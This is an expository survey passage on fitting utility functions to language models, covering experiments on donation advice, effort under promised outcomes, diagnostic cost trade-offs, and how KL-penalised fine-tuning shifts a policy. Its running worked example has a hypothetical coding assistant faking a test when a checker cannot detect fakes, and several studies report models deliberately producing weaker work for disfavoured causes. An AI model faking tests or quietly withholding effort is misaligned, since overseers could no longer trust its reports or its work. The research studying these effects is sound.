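If developers can measure a model's utilities, they may also be able to change them. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with a simulated citizens' assembly, a panel meant to represent the public. For each of 12,746 questions, Llama 3.3 70B role-played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data and randomly assigned political parties. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until its probability of answering "A" approached the share of simulated citizens who chose "A". To preserve the model's other abilities, they penalized changes in its internal activity on ordinary text.

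On questions held out from training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Its positions on US policy also moved away from the tight cluster that most language models form. Fine-tuning can therefore change a measured ranking, and the change extends to new pairs. But the questions drew on only 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model could have answered most new pairs by learning where each outcome ranks.

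The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The share of answers that matched its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent after the fine-tuning. They took this to mean that the model still used its utilities, although most of its answers did not match that option in either case. They describe the method as a proof of concept because the citizens were simulated too.

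### Values or consistent answers?

A program could score every outcome by how favourably people write about it online, and always pick the outcome with the higher score. Its choices would contain no cycles, a utility function would fit them perfectly, and a probe could find the scores inside it. Yet the program would have learned only what sounds good to other people. The scores of similar programs from different companies would also match, as the utilities of large language models increasingly do. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data causes this convergence.

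A program that reacted only to tone would produce the gap between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens". To produce the lottery results, it would also have to weigh the prizes by their chances, so large models probably do more than react to tone. A good fit shows that a model ranks outcomes consistently when asked, and the broad ranking is stable enough to predict further answers. An exchange rate such as ten American lives to one Japanese life is much less reliable. It describes a model's answers to one kind of prompt, given without reasoning, and changing the prompt or letting the model reason can change the rate severalfold.

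## Do fitted utilities predict what a model does in other tasks?

Fitted utilities predict a model's advice and its choice of tasks fairly well, but in experiments from 2026, they predicted almost nothing about how well the model did the work. This matters because a strange ranking, such as valuing one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, would do little harm if it affected only answers to survey questions, but much more if it affected whom a model helped.

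### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked five unnamed frontier models which of two entities had "the most positive impact on the world". They asked about all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities that could receive donations, and used the answers to compute Elo ratings, a simple kind of fitted utility. They then mentioned the same entities in separate requests, without telling the models to act on their preferences.

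| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preferences, lowest and highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Advising a lottery winner which of two entities should get $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing donation advice more often for less-preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions more accurately when a right answer would earn money for a preferred entity | −0.24 to 0.64 |

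The first result does not establish that the model has preferences of its own. Someone who asks where to donate usually wants to know what would do the most good, which is nearly the question that produced the ratings. A model without preferences would show the same correlation if it gave consistent answers about which entities do good. Still, users who ask for advice do receive the model's ranking.

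Refusals are a harder test because refusing differs from choosing. For the advice results, the researchers used prompts that pushed the models to comply. Without those prompts the models often refused, so they repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when a pair included a low-ranked entity. Two low-ranked entities together increased refusals by more than the sum of their separate effects.

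The cause may be controversy rather than a preference, though. A controversial entity could get a low rating for its impact and also make a model reluctant to take sides. The reasons three of the models gave for refusing fit this explanation. These models cited neutrality in 27 to 30 percent of refusals about the lowest-ranked quarter of entities, but in only 1 or 2 percent of refusals about the highest-ranked quarter.

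The effects on accuracy were tiny and inconsistent. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages for a user who promised to donate a $1,000 prize to one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear relationship. The correlation of 0.64 comes from a model whose accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for its least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, so it can be high even when the rise is negligible.

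Longer tasks showed no significant effect. The models worked on behalf of their five most and five least preferred entities, using web search and other tools to answer research questions from the GAIA test and to solve hacking puzzles. On GAIA, each model made 1,325 attempts for each group. If it succeeded about half the time, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 4 percentage points. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could not have detected one as small as 0.6 points.

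### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to begin the task they chose, whereas a model that recommends a donation doesn't have to do anything afterwards. The models chose the shorter of two versions more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This held even when the outputs were equally long.

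The researchers also fitted feature weights to the models' choices of which questions to answer. A question lost 310 Elo points if the person asking would probably find an honest answer unwelcome. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a model would choose an otherwise similar question over it 86 percent of the time. A high potential to help the person added 204 points. The sizes of these weights are uncertain because the language models that labelled the questions agreed with one another only moderately.

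Models' self-reported motivation also predicts such choices. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models chose one of two tasks to carry out. When a model chose the same task on both attempts, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the alternative.

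### Working for a preferred outcome

A model that prefers an outcome in a survey might also work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models and four tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. The outcomes included saving people of a given nationality or religion, saving animals, and enacting policies.

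The researchers had fitted each model's utilities for these outcomes, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then built 8,400 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the outcome, which came from the top third of the model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing the promised outcome. For comparison, the researchers also varied other parts of the prompt.

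| Difference between the two prompts | Entry counted | Win rate, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| With or without an instruction to try hard | With | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

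Whether a model preferred an outcome made almost no difference to the judges' verdicts. In the main comparison, the judges declared ties in about 54% of pairs, favoured the high-ranked outcome in about 24%, and the low-ranked one in about 22%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-ranked outcome. A larger utility gap didn't reliably produce one, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

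The null result is informative because the models could do better work and the same judges could recognise it. Telling a model to try hard produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations.

### What the harmful causes imply

Entries written for harmful causes lost about 60% of their comparisons with entries written for no cause, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. They were also shorter, by about 15 words for essays and 20 for grant abstracts. The promise in the sentence about the sponsor could therefore change the quality of an essay on an unrelated topic.

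One explanation is that a model works less hard for an outcome with very low utility. Zhou and Ackerman did not fit utilities for the harmful causes, so they could not test this directly. Most outcomes in their main comparison were at least slightly good, even low-ranked ones such as the rescue of a single cockroach. The exceptions were among the policies, some of which the models strongly disfavoured, such as a nationwide ban on abortion. Ackerman has said in online discussion that, at the largest utility gaps, higher-utility outcomes had an advantage only when they were policies. This seemed to reflect worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for favoured ones.

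Another explanation is that the models had learned to avoid assisting harmful projects. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and a poor essay could be a weaker form of refusal. In that case the models would be responding to a feature of the action ("helps a harmful project") and not to the state of the world.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling the model that a winning essay would stop a harmful project. A model that assigns the project a very low utility should then work harder than usual, while one that has only learned not to assist such projects would not be expected to.

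### Unable to vary effort, or trained not to?

Ranking an outcome requires only a comparison, but working for it also requires a connection between effort and the outcome. For a utility maximiser, that connection is

gain from trying harder = Δp × [U(outcome) − U(no outcome)] − cost of effort

where Δp is how much the effort raises the chance of winning.

Suppose trying hard raises the chance of winning by 0.25, and the high-ranked outcome has a utility 2 units above the low-ranked one. Trying hard then adds 0.5 more expected utility when the high-ranked outcome is at stake. If a model tried hard in 50 percent of runs for the low-ranked outcome, a logistic choice rule would predict that it tries hard in 62 percent of runs for the high-ranked one.

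The difference would disappear if the model thought the competition was fictional, because winning would change nothing. Ackerman replied to this objection online that the models rarely expressed this suspicion in their written reasoning, and that the harmful causes had an effect in the same kind of prompt. This makes disbelief less likely, but a model may avoid helping with a harmful project even if it thinks the project is fictional.

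An instruction to try hard produced entries that easily beat those from the ordinary prompt, so the models apparently do not always do their best. Entries for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6 percent of comparisons with the same ordinary-prompt entries. If the models always did their best, neither the instruction nor a preferred outcome could improve their work much. For instance, if training had given careful work a utility advantage of 5 whatever the outcome, the model in the example would try hard in 99.3 percent of runs for the low-ranked outcome and 99.6 percent for the high-ranked one.

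Developers reward good answers regardless of who benefits, so a model may learn to work to the same standard for everyone unless the prompt asks for something different. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the influence of preferences, and that this influence could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. They also suggest that the preferences may be associations learned from text, with no goal behind them. Testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training would help distinguish these explanations.

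In the motivation study, Nahum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between the motivation models reported before a task and the judged quality of their work. This may not contradict the point above, because the correlation is across different tasks, one of which was to count to a billion. A model could report low motivation because it expects to do a task badly.

The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping the task fixed and adding a sentence before it. Models reliably did worse work when told that their effort would make no difference and that there was no point in trying hard. Offering them $1,000 had mixed effects. The discouraging sentence is close to an instruction to do less, so this result is more like the effect of telling a model to try hard than a response to a payoff.

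### The implied costs of a wrong diagnosis

In the writing competition, the models had to infer that effort might affect the outcome. In a medical decision, the link between choice and outcome is more direct, because the choice itself determines which error is possible. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, a fever or infant colic. In separate requests, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out, or defer.

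Yamin and colleagues assumed that each mistake or deferral has a fixed cost:

loss = c_FP for a false positive, c_FN for a false negative, c_defer for a deferral, and 0 for a correct diagnosis

A false positive is a diagnosis of a condition that the patient doesn't have, and a false negative is a failure to diagnose one that the patient does have. If the model believes the condition is present with probability p, its expected losses are

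diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP
rule out: p × c_FN
defer: c_defer

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. For a patient with a 0.3 probability of having the condition, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.7, ruling it out 1.2 and deferring 0.5, so deferring is best. With these losses, the model should rule the condition out below a probability of 0.125, diagnose it above 0.5, and defer in between.

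The researchers allowed for inconsistent choices with the logit model, treating expected loss as negative utility. In the example, this gives probabilities of 43 percent for deferring, 35 percent for diagnosing and 21 percent for ruling out. They used the stated probabilities to estimate which losses best explained the actual decisions. Only the ratios between these losses have a clear meaning, because their scale depends on how noisy the choices are.

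They then counted how often each model took the action with the lowest expected loss, calculated from either the fitted losses or the losses the model itself stated.

| Model | Costs stated for the condition in general | Costs stated for each patient | Costs fitted to ordinary decisions | Costs fitted when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
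| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to calculate the score. A very simple policy can also produce a high score. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a low deferral cost explains that behaviour whether or not the model weighs false positives against false negatives.

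The scores for stated costs may also be low because the prompt asked what the costs should be, not which costs the model had used. Still, a hospital could not rely on these models' statements to learn how they trade one error against another.

### Changing the costs and the probabilities separately

If a model combines separate beliefs and preferences, changing one should have a predictable effect while the other stays the same. Yamin and colleagues tested this by writing new costs into the prompt. For each case, they predicted how much the model's total loss under the new costs would fall if it adopted them and kept its beliefs.

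The predicted improvements correlated with the actual ones at 0.56. The models only partly adopted the new costs. Most of the fitted cost ratios moved towards the target, but some stopped short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as models reverting to their own preferences, but that does not explain the overshooting.

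When the researchers replaced the target costs with costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. These costs were fitted to the same decisions they were used to explain, so the result is not a forecast. It does show that a change in costs, with beliefs held fixed, describes the prompt's effect.

The result was very different when the researchers supplied the true probabilities. They predicted how much each model would improve if its beliefs were corrected and its costs stayed the same, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. Adding the probabilities had also changed the costs implied by the models' decisions. The models deferred less, as if deferral now had a higher cost.

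In the earlier example, a model with a deferral cost of 0.5 defers when p is 0.3, because diagnosing has an expected loss of 0.7. If its implied deferral cost rises to 0.8 when the prompt includes a probability, it diagnoses the condition instead, even if the supplied probability matches what it already believed. A prediction that assumes the cost is still 0.5 would therefore be wrong. When Yamin and colleagues allowed for the change in costs, the correlation rose to 0.75.

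The researchers saw a similar shift when they gave each model its own earlier probability estimates. Those estimates contained no new medical information, so a model with stable beliefs and costs should have made the same decisions. Small errors in the stated probabilities are unlikely to explain the shift, because adding noise that moved the probabilities by about 10 percent changed the median fitted cost ratios for ordinary decisions by at most 2.5 percent.

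Smaller models can fail to keep the two apart in the other direction, by changing their beliefs when only the costs change. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, studied this in six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one case, a university had to decide whether to help a student who might drop out. Unnecessary help cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000, so helping was right whenever the probability of dropping out exceeded

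c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 100 / 1,100 = 9.1 percent

The models sometimes gave a different probability when the prompt mentioned costs, and sometimes chose an action that their stated probability did not support. Fine-tuning them on this decision rule made them substantially more consistent, often even on subjects and wordings absent from the training data.

A model's beliefs can be separated from its preferences reasonably well in some settings. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) examined how models decided which contracts to accept when they might fail at the work. Their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, and a utility function over profit described those decisions.

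### Why advice carries over and effort does not

When a model answers a preference question or recommends a donation, it compares two named options and replies with one of them. A ranking fitted to its preference answers therefore has a good chance of predicting its donation recommendations. Writing an essay doesn't involve such a comparison, even if the prompt promises an outcome if the essay wins. That outcome can influence the essay only if the model connects it to winning, and winning to better writing, without being told to. An instruction to try hard can influence the essay without those connections.

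The diagnosis experiments show that even a choice between named options depends on what the prompt includes. For the same patient, the same model may defer when the prompt gives only symptoms but commit to a diagnosis when it also gives a probability. Utilities fitted to the model's choices under one prompt therefore may not describe its decisions under the other, although the medical facts are the same.

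Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their results support this for hidden differences in effort in the models they tested, which did not include the most advanced ones. The conclusion is less reassuring about the advice models give. A model that ranks lives by nationality might write equally good grant abstracts for projects in two countries, but favour one country when a charity asks where to spend its money.

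Asking the coding assistant whether an honest failure is better than a faked test might reveal what it would advise a programmer to do. But to predict whether the assistant will fake a test itself, an observer would need to fit the weights to its behaviour in real coding sessions, including some where the prompt doesn't mention honesty.

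## Does fine-tuning write a utility function into the policy?

Fine-tuning writes a utility function into the policy in a limited sense. When developers fine-tune a model on a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the best possible policy adds the reward to the model's old tendencies, as if both were terms in one utility function. But this result covers only the prompts used in training. Many changes in a model's feature weights can produce the same behaviour on those prompts and different behaviour on other prompts.

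### The best policy under a penalised reward

Suppose r(x, y) is the reward for giving reply y to prompt x. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the replies that π gives. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

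Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy as follows. For any one prompt:

1. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β.
2. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), this equals the average of log[π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))].
3. The expression π_ref × exp(r/β) is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all replies. Let Z(x) be its sum, and let π* be the expression divided by Z(x). The quantity to minimise is now the average of log(π/π*), minus log Z(x).
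4. The average of log(π/π*) is the divergence between π and π*, which is smallest when the two are equal. The other term doesn't depend on π. The best policy is therefore π*.

Written out, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The coding assistant fakes a test in 27 percent of runs, so the odds of faking are e⁻¹. Suppose a checker that cannot detect fakes gives the faked test a reward of 1 and the honest report 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds by exp(1/0.5) = e², which makes them e¹, so the assistant now fakes the test in 73 percent of runs. The average reward is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.23, for a score of 0.50. Leaving the policy unchanged would have scored 0.27, and faking every time only 0.34, because the penalty for such a large change is 0.66.

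### Old tendencies plus new reward

The same formula can be written as a logit choice rule:

π*(y|x) is proportional to exp( [β log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)] / β )

The policy chooses as if each reply had a utility of β log π_ref + r, with noise of size β. Dividing this utility by β gives the units used so far for the coding assistant. In those units, faking started 1 below honest reporting, the reward added 2, and faking ended 1 above.

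A trained policy can therefore have different priorities from the reward it was trained on. The checker gave honesty no weight, but the assistant still reports honestly in 27 percent of runs because it started out favouring honesty. Initial tendencies matter even more for rare replies. If the reference policy gives one reply a millionth of the probability of another, the rare reply needs a reward advantage of 6.9 to become equally likely when β is 0.5. A reply that starts with zero probability stays there regardless of its reward.

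The term log π_ref is the trivial utility function again, with a separate entry for every reply, so the sum is no easier to write down than the policy itself. The formula is useful because it predicts how fine-tuning changes the policy: for any two replies to a training prompt, the log odds should shift by the difference in reward divided by β. Someone who knows the old choice rates, the reward and β can test this.

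A year before Rafailov and colleagues, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the formula differently in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference policy as a prior, the reward as evidence, and the fine-tuned policy as the posterior. In the example, prior odds of e⁻¹ times a likelihood ratio of e² give posterior odds of e¹. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the replies with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They credit the penalised method's success to minimising a divergence rather than to maximising reward, because other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning.

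This is a reason to doubt that "reward maximiser" is the natural description of a fine-tuned model, but we can't tell from behaviour which of the two interpretations is right, because both assign the same probability to any given reply. The Bayesian version is still in use. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for the sequences of states that an agent passes through in a long task.

Real training may not reach the optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the network's parameters that produces exactly the target distribution. Developers can also stop training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference. When training is stopped early, the β in the training code may be a poor guide to how far the odds have shifted.

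### Reading a reward back from the policy

Rafailov and colleagues' main idea was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is called the implicit reward. Anyone who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can calculate it. For the coding assistant, the probability of faking rose from 0.27 to 0.73, so its implicit reward is 0.5 × log(0.73/0.27) = 0.5. The probability of honest reporting fell from 0.73 to 0.27, so its implicit reward is −0.5. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between the checker's rewards of 1 and 0.

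The individual values do not match and cannot be recovered from the two policies. If the checker had given 8 for the faked test and 7 for the honest report, the trained policy would have been the same. Adding any amount f(x) to the reward for every reply to prompt x multiplies both each reply's numerator in the formula and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that f(x) also cancels from the Bradley–Terry rule.

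An implicit reward can therefore rank two replies to one prompt but not replies to different prompts. For instance, it doesn't show whether the developers rewarded honesty about a serious bug more than honesty about a trivial one. Its scale also depends on β. An observer who wrongly assumed that β was 1 would calculate a reward difference of 2.

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy through its implicit reward. Developers put this reward into the Bradley–Terry rule and adjust the policy until the rule fits people's comparisons of replies. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning at summarising posts and at single-turn dialogue.

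The policy need not choose an option as often as people preferred it. If people preferred the faked test in 73 percent of comparisons, the fitted reward difference would be 1. With β at 0.5, the assistant would happen to fake the test at the same rate. Rafailov and colleagues used a default of 0.1. That value would shift the log odds by 10 and make the assistant fake the test in 99.99 percent of runs. The size of a fine-tuned model's weights reflects both the strength of people's preferences and a setting that the developers chose.

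Rafailov and colleagues left open how well a policy trained this way would generalise out of distribution. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with those from explicit reward models, which calculate a score from the network's internal activity. Even when the two kinds share the same data, loss function and starting model, implicit rewards tend to generalise worse, especially out of distribution. Razin and colleagues think this is mainly because implicit rewards rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

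Anyone who infers a model's new utility function from its change in probabilities could mistake a preference for certain wording for a preference for honesty. For example, if the implicit reward is higher for honest reports partly because they contain the words "I was unable to", an equally honest report in different words would get a lower score.

### Three sets of weights that fit the same training

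Even a perfect fit to the training data does not determine the feature weights. The assistant began with a weight of 1 on passing tests and 2 on honesty. Training moved the utility of faking from 1 below that of honest reporting to 1 above it. It could have done so by raising the weight on passing by 2, by lowering the weight on honesty by 2, or by raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1.

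If a user asks the assistant about something that involves no tests, and the assistant can report honestly or dishonestly, only the weight on honesty matters.

| Change during training | Weight on passing | Weight on honesty | Rate of faking in training | Rate of honesty in the new choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 1 | 2 | 27% | 88% |
| Passing up by 2 | 3 | 2 | 73% | 88% |
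| Honesty down by 2 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| Each by 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

The last three rows have the same reward and the same penalty, because the penalty counts only departures on training prompts, and all three are optimal. Infinitely many other choices of weights are also optimal. One of them lowers the weight on passing by 1 and the weight on honesty by 3, and with those weights the assistant gives the honest report only 27 percent of the time.

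What the network learns depends on how training adjusts its parameters. If the two weights were the parameters, ordinary gradient descent would change each by 1, because each affects the choice equally. But a language model has billions of parameters, and none of them is simply a weight on honesty.

Developers can narrow the possibilities by training on more varied prompts. If they included choices between honest and dishonest reports, and rewarded both equally, the best policy would still choose the honest report 88 percent of the time. Of the sets of weights in the table, only the one with more weight on passing would then remain optimal. An observer who cannot change the training can still test the three trained versions by offering each a choice between a repaired bug and an honest failure. They would choose the repair 95, 73 and 88 percent of the time.

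### Installing an attitude to risk

A more direct test is to choose a utility function, train a model on the behaviour it implies, and try to recover the function from the model's new choices. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B and the portfolio choices described earlier. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the utility gap for a chosen level of risk aversion and trained the model to produce a matching logit gap. They then estimated the model's risk aversion from pairs it had not seen.

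The last column below applies the fitted formula to the earlier choice between the cautious portfolio and the bold one.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Target risk aversion | Recovered | Predicted choice of the bold portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 0.0091 | 49% |
| Nearly indifferent to risk | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 98% |
| Moderately averse to risk | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 73% |

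Both targets lie outside the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, although they say both lie inside. The targets are about four standard errors from the lower estimate and three and a half from the higher one. These differences are too small to matter in practice. The formula also explained more than 99 percent of the variation in logit gaps, up from 89 percent before fine-tuning.

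An earlier version of the training shows that a model can learn the right trade-off without choosing consistently in other ways. It matched the logit gaps in pairs and recovered both risk targets just as well. But when a clearly worse third portfolio joined a pair, the odds between the first two still changed, by a factor of nearly 5 in the model that was almost indifferent to risk. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for this shift and for several other inconsistencies, such as favouring the letter A. The final models did much better on independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they had been trained specifically to satisfy it, so their scores are weak evidence that installing a utility function makes a model's choices consistent.

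This experiment used only one-letter answers to questions about portfolios. The model might have learned a general attitude to risk or just a formula to apply to two numbers in a familiar sentence, and either would produce these results.

### Selfish and moral agents

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on one game and tested them on others. The training game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees whether the first cooperated or defected before choosing. Each copy learned from 400 worked examples that calculated the best strategy for its utility function. The selfish agent's utility was its own expected points. The moral agent's utility gave half its weight to those points and half to the points it would get if its opponent followed the same strategy.

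Lu and colleagues then had both agents play this game, along with a trust game and an ultimatum game, and fitted a utility function that also allowed for aversion to inequality.

| Weight | GPT-4o before | Selfish agent: target | Selfish agent: recovered | Moral agent: target | Moral agent: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What if everyone did this?" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Dislike of having more than the other player | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
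| Dislike of having less | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |

The moral agent's moral weight came fairly close to its target, but the agent kept most of GPT-4o's dislike of being ahead. The selfish agent's moral weight moved away from its target. Lu and colleagues suggest that the data may not be enough to estimate this weight well, because it has little effect when an agent expects others to play as it does. They present the fitted numbers as a summary of behaviour, not as the model's internal preferences.

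The individual games reveal more than the averages. When the selfish agent moved second in the prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperated, as its utility function requires, whereas GPT-4o had cooperated 98 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated. In the trust game, the second player always earns more by keeping the whole investment than by sharing it, but the selfish agent shared it 55 percent of the time.

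In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Both utility functions used in fine-tuning assign higher utility to accepting 15 points than to rejecting the offer, which leaves only 10. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o accepted this offer in 54 percent of sessions. Afterwards, the selfish agent never accepted it and the moral agent accepted it in 2 percent, so training moved both agents further from the choice with the higher utility.

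The selfish agent also made a mistake in the game it had trained on. It always cooperated when it moved first, even in a scenario where its own stated beliefs favoured defecting. There, it said opponents would cooperate 50 percent of the time if it cooperated and 47 percent of the time if it defected. Cooperating was therefore worth 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 10 = 27.5 points, and defecting was worth 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15 ≈ 50. Lu and colleagues point out that cooperating was the best first move in many of the training examples. The agent seems to have learned to make that move better than it learned to calculate which move was worth more.

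### From games to cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on dilemmas about self-driving cars. The selfish agent's willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives was 87.5 out of 100 when its fellow passenger was a coworker, but 20 when the passenger was a family member. The moral agent's was about 66 in both cases. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the installed preferences carried over to a new domain.

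The evidence that fine-tuning writes a utility function into the policy is weaker than it looks. The selfish agent's utility function counts only its own payoff, and its own life is at stake in both cases, so the function doesn't explain why its answers differ between them. The moral agent's answers hardly differ from GPT-4o's, which were 71 and 66. Fine-tuning clearly changed the selfish agent's answers, but nobody could have predicted the change from its utility function.

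In another test, two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. Two firms that each maximise their own profit in a single round would charge 1.47, while a monopolist that sold both products would charge 1.93. When the prompt encouraged competition, the selfish agents' prices scattered around 1.47, as their utility function predicts. The moral agents often charged slightly less than 1.47.

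The installed function predicts higher prices, although lower ones may sound like the moral choice. It includes the sellers' profits but leaves out the customers, so a seller who asks "what if we both charged this?" has a reason to move towards the monopoly price. With equal weight on the selfish and moral terms, the single-round equilibrium price would be about 1.71. The agent may instead have generalised from the word "moral" or from the cooperative tone of its examples. The experiment had only three runs of 300 rounds for each pairing, so the exact prices are uncertain.

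Fine-tuning also improved GPT-4o's scores on tests of social bias and of resistance to prompts designed to bypass its safety training, although neither utility function includes terms for these.

### Moral rewards in a repeated game

Lu and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, trained their models to imitate the choices that a utility function implies. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead used reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, so the formula for the penalised optimum applies more directly. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players move at once. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

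| Reward | What it scores | Behaviour after training against an opponent that copies the last move |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own points | Defects |
| Norm-based | −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never defects against a cooperator |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | Cooperates |
| Selfish plus norm | Own points, with the −3 penalty | Defects about half the time, but avoids defecting against a cooperator |

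Moral training could also largely undo selfish training. Agents trained for 500 episodes on the selfish reward and then for 500 on a moral one behaved much like agents trained only on the moral reward.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents on four other games, with new names for the two actions. The agent trained on the norm rarely defected against a cooperator in any game. The utilitarian agent cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in games where defecting would sometimes have raised the players' total score. A utility function that adds up both players' points would therefore have mispredicted its behaviour in those games, while the rule "cooperate" would have predicted it well.

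The payoffs in the training game explain why training could not prevent this. If the opponent cooperates, the joint total is 6 when the agent cooperates and 4 when it defects. If the opponent defects, the totals are 4 and 2. Cooperating adds 2 in both cases, so the utilitarian reward for any round equals a reward of 2 for cooperating plus an amount that depends only on the opponent's move. That amount cancels out of the agent's choice, just as f(x) cancels from the penalised optimum, so rewarding the joint total in a single round of this game is equivalent to rewarding cooperation.

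Some of what the agents learned was even narrower than "cooperate". In training, the actions had the arbitrary names "action1" and "action2". When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of these names in a test, the model's behaviour changed, which suggests that its strategy depended partly on the names themselves. The agents also tended to repeat their choices from the game on unrelated prompts that used the same names but listed no payoffs.

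The results are harder to interpret because the training prompt asked which action the model would take "to achieve the highest possible score in points" (slides by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025). The moral rewards conflicted with this request, because defecting often earns the highest score. An agent that learned to cooperate may have come to value cooperation, or it may have learned to give a different answer to a question about points.

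A second training game in which defecting raised the joint total would at least distinguish the utilitarian reward from the rule "cooperate". An agent that kept cooperating in that game would lose reward, and the utilitarian reward and the rule would no longer have the same penalised optimum.

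## Can feature weights predict how a trained agent behaves in new situations?

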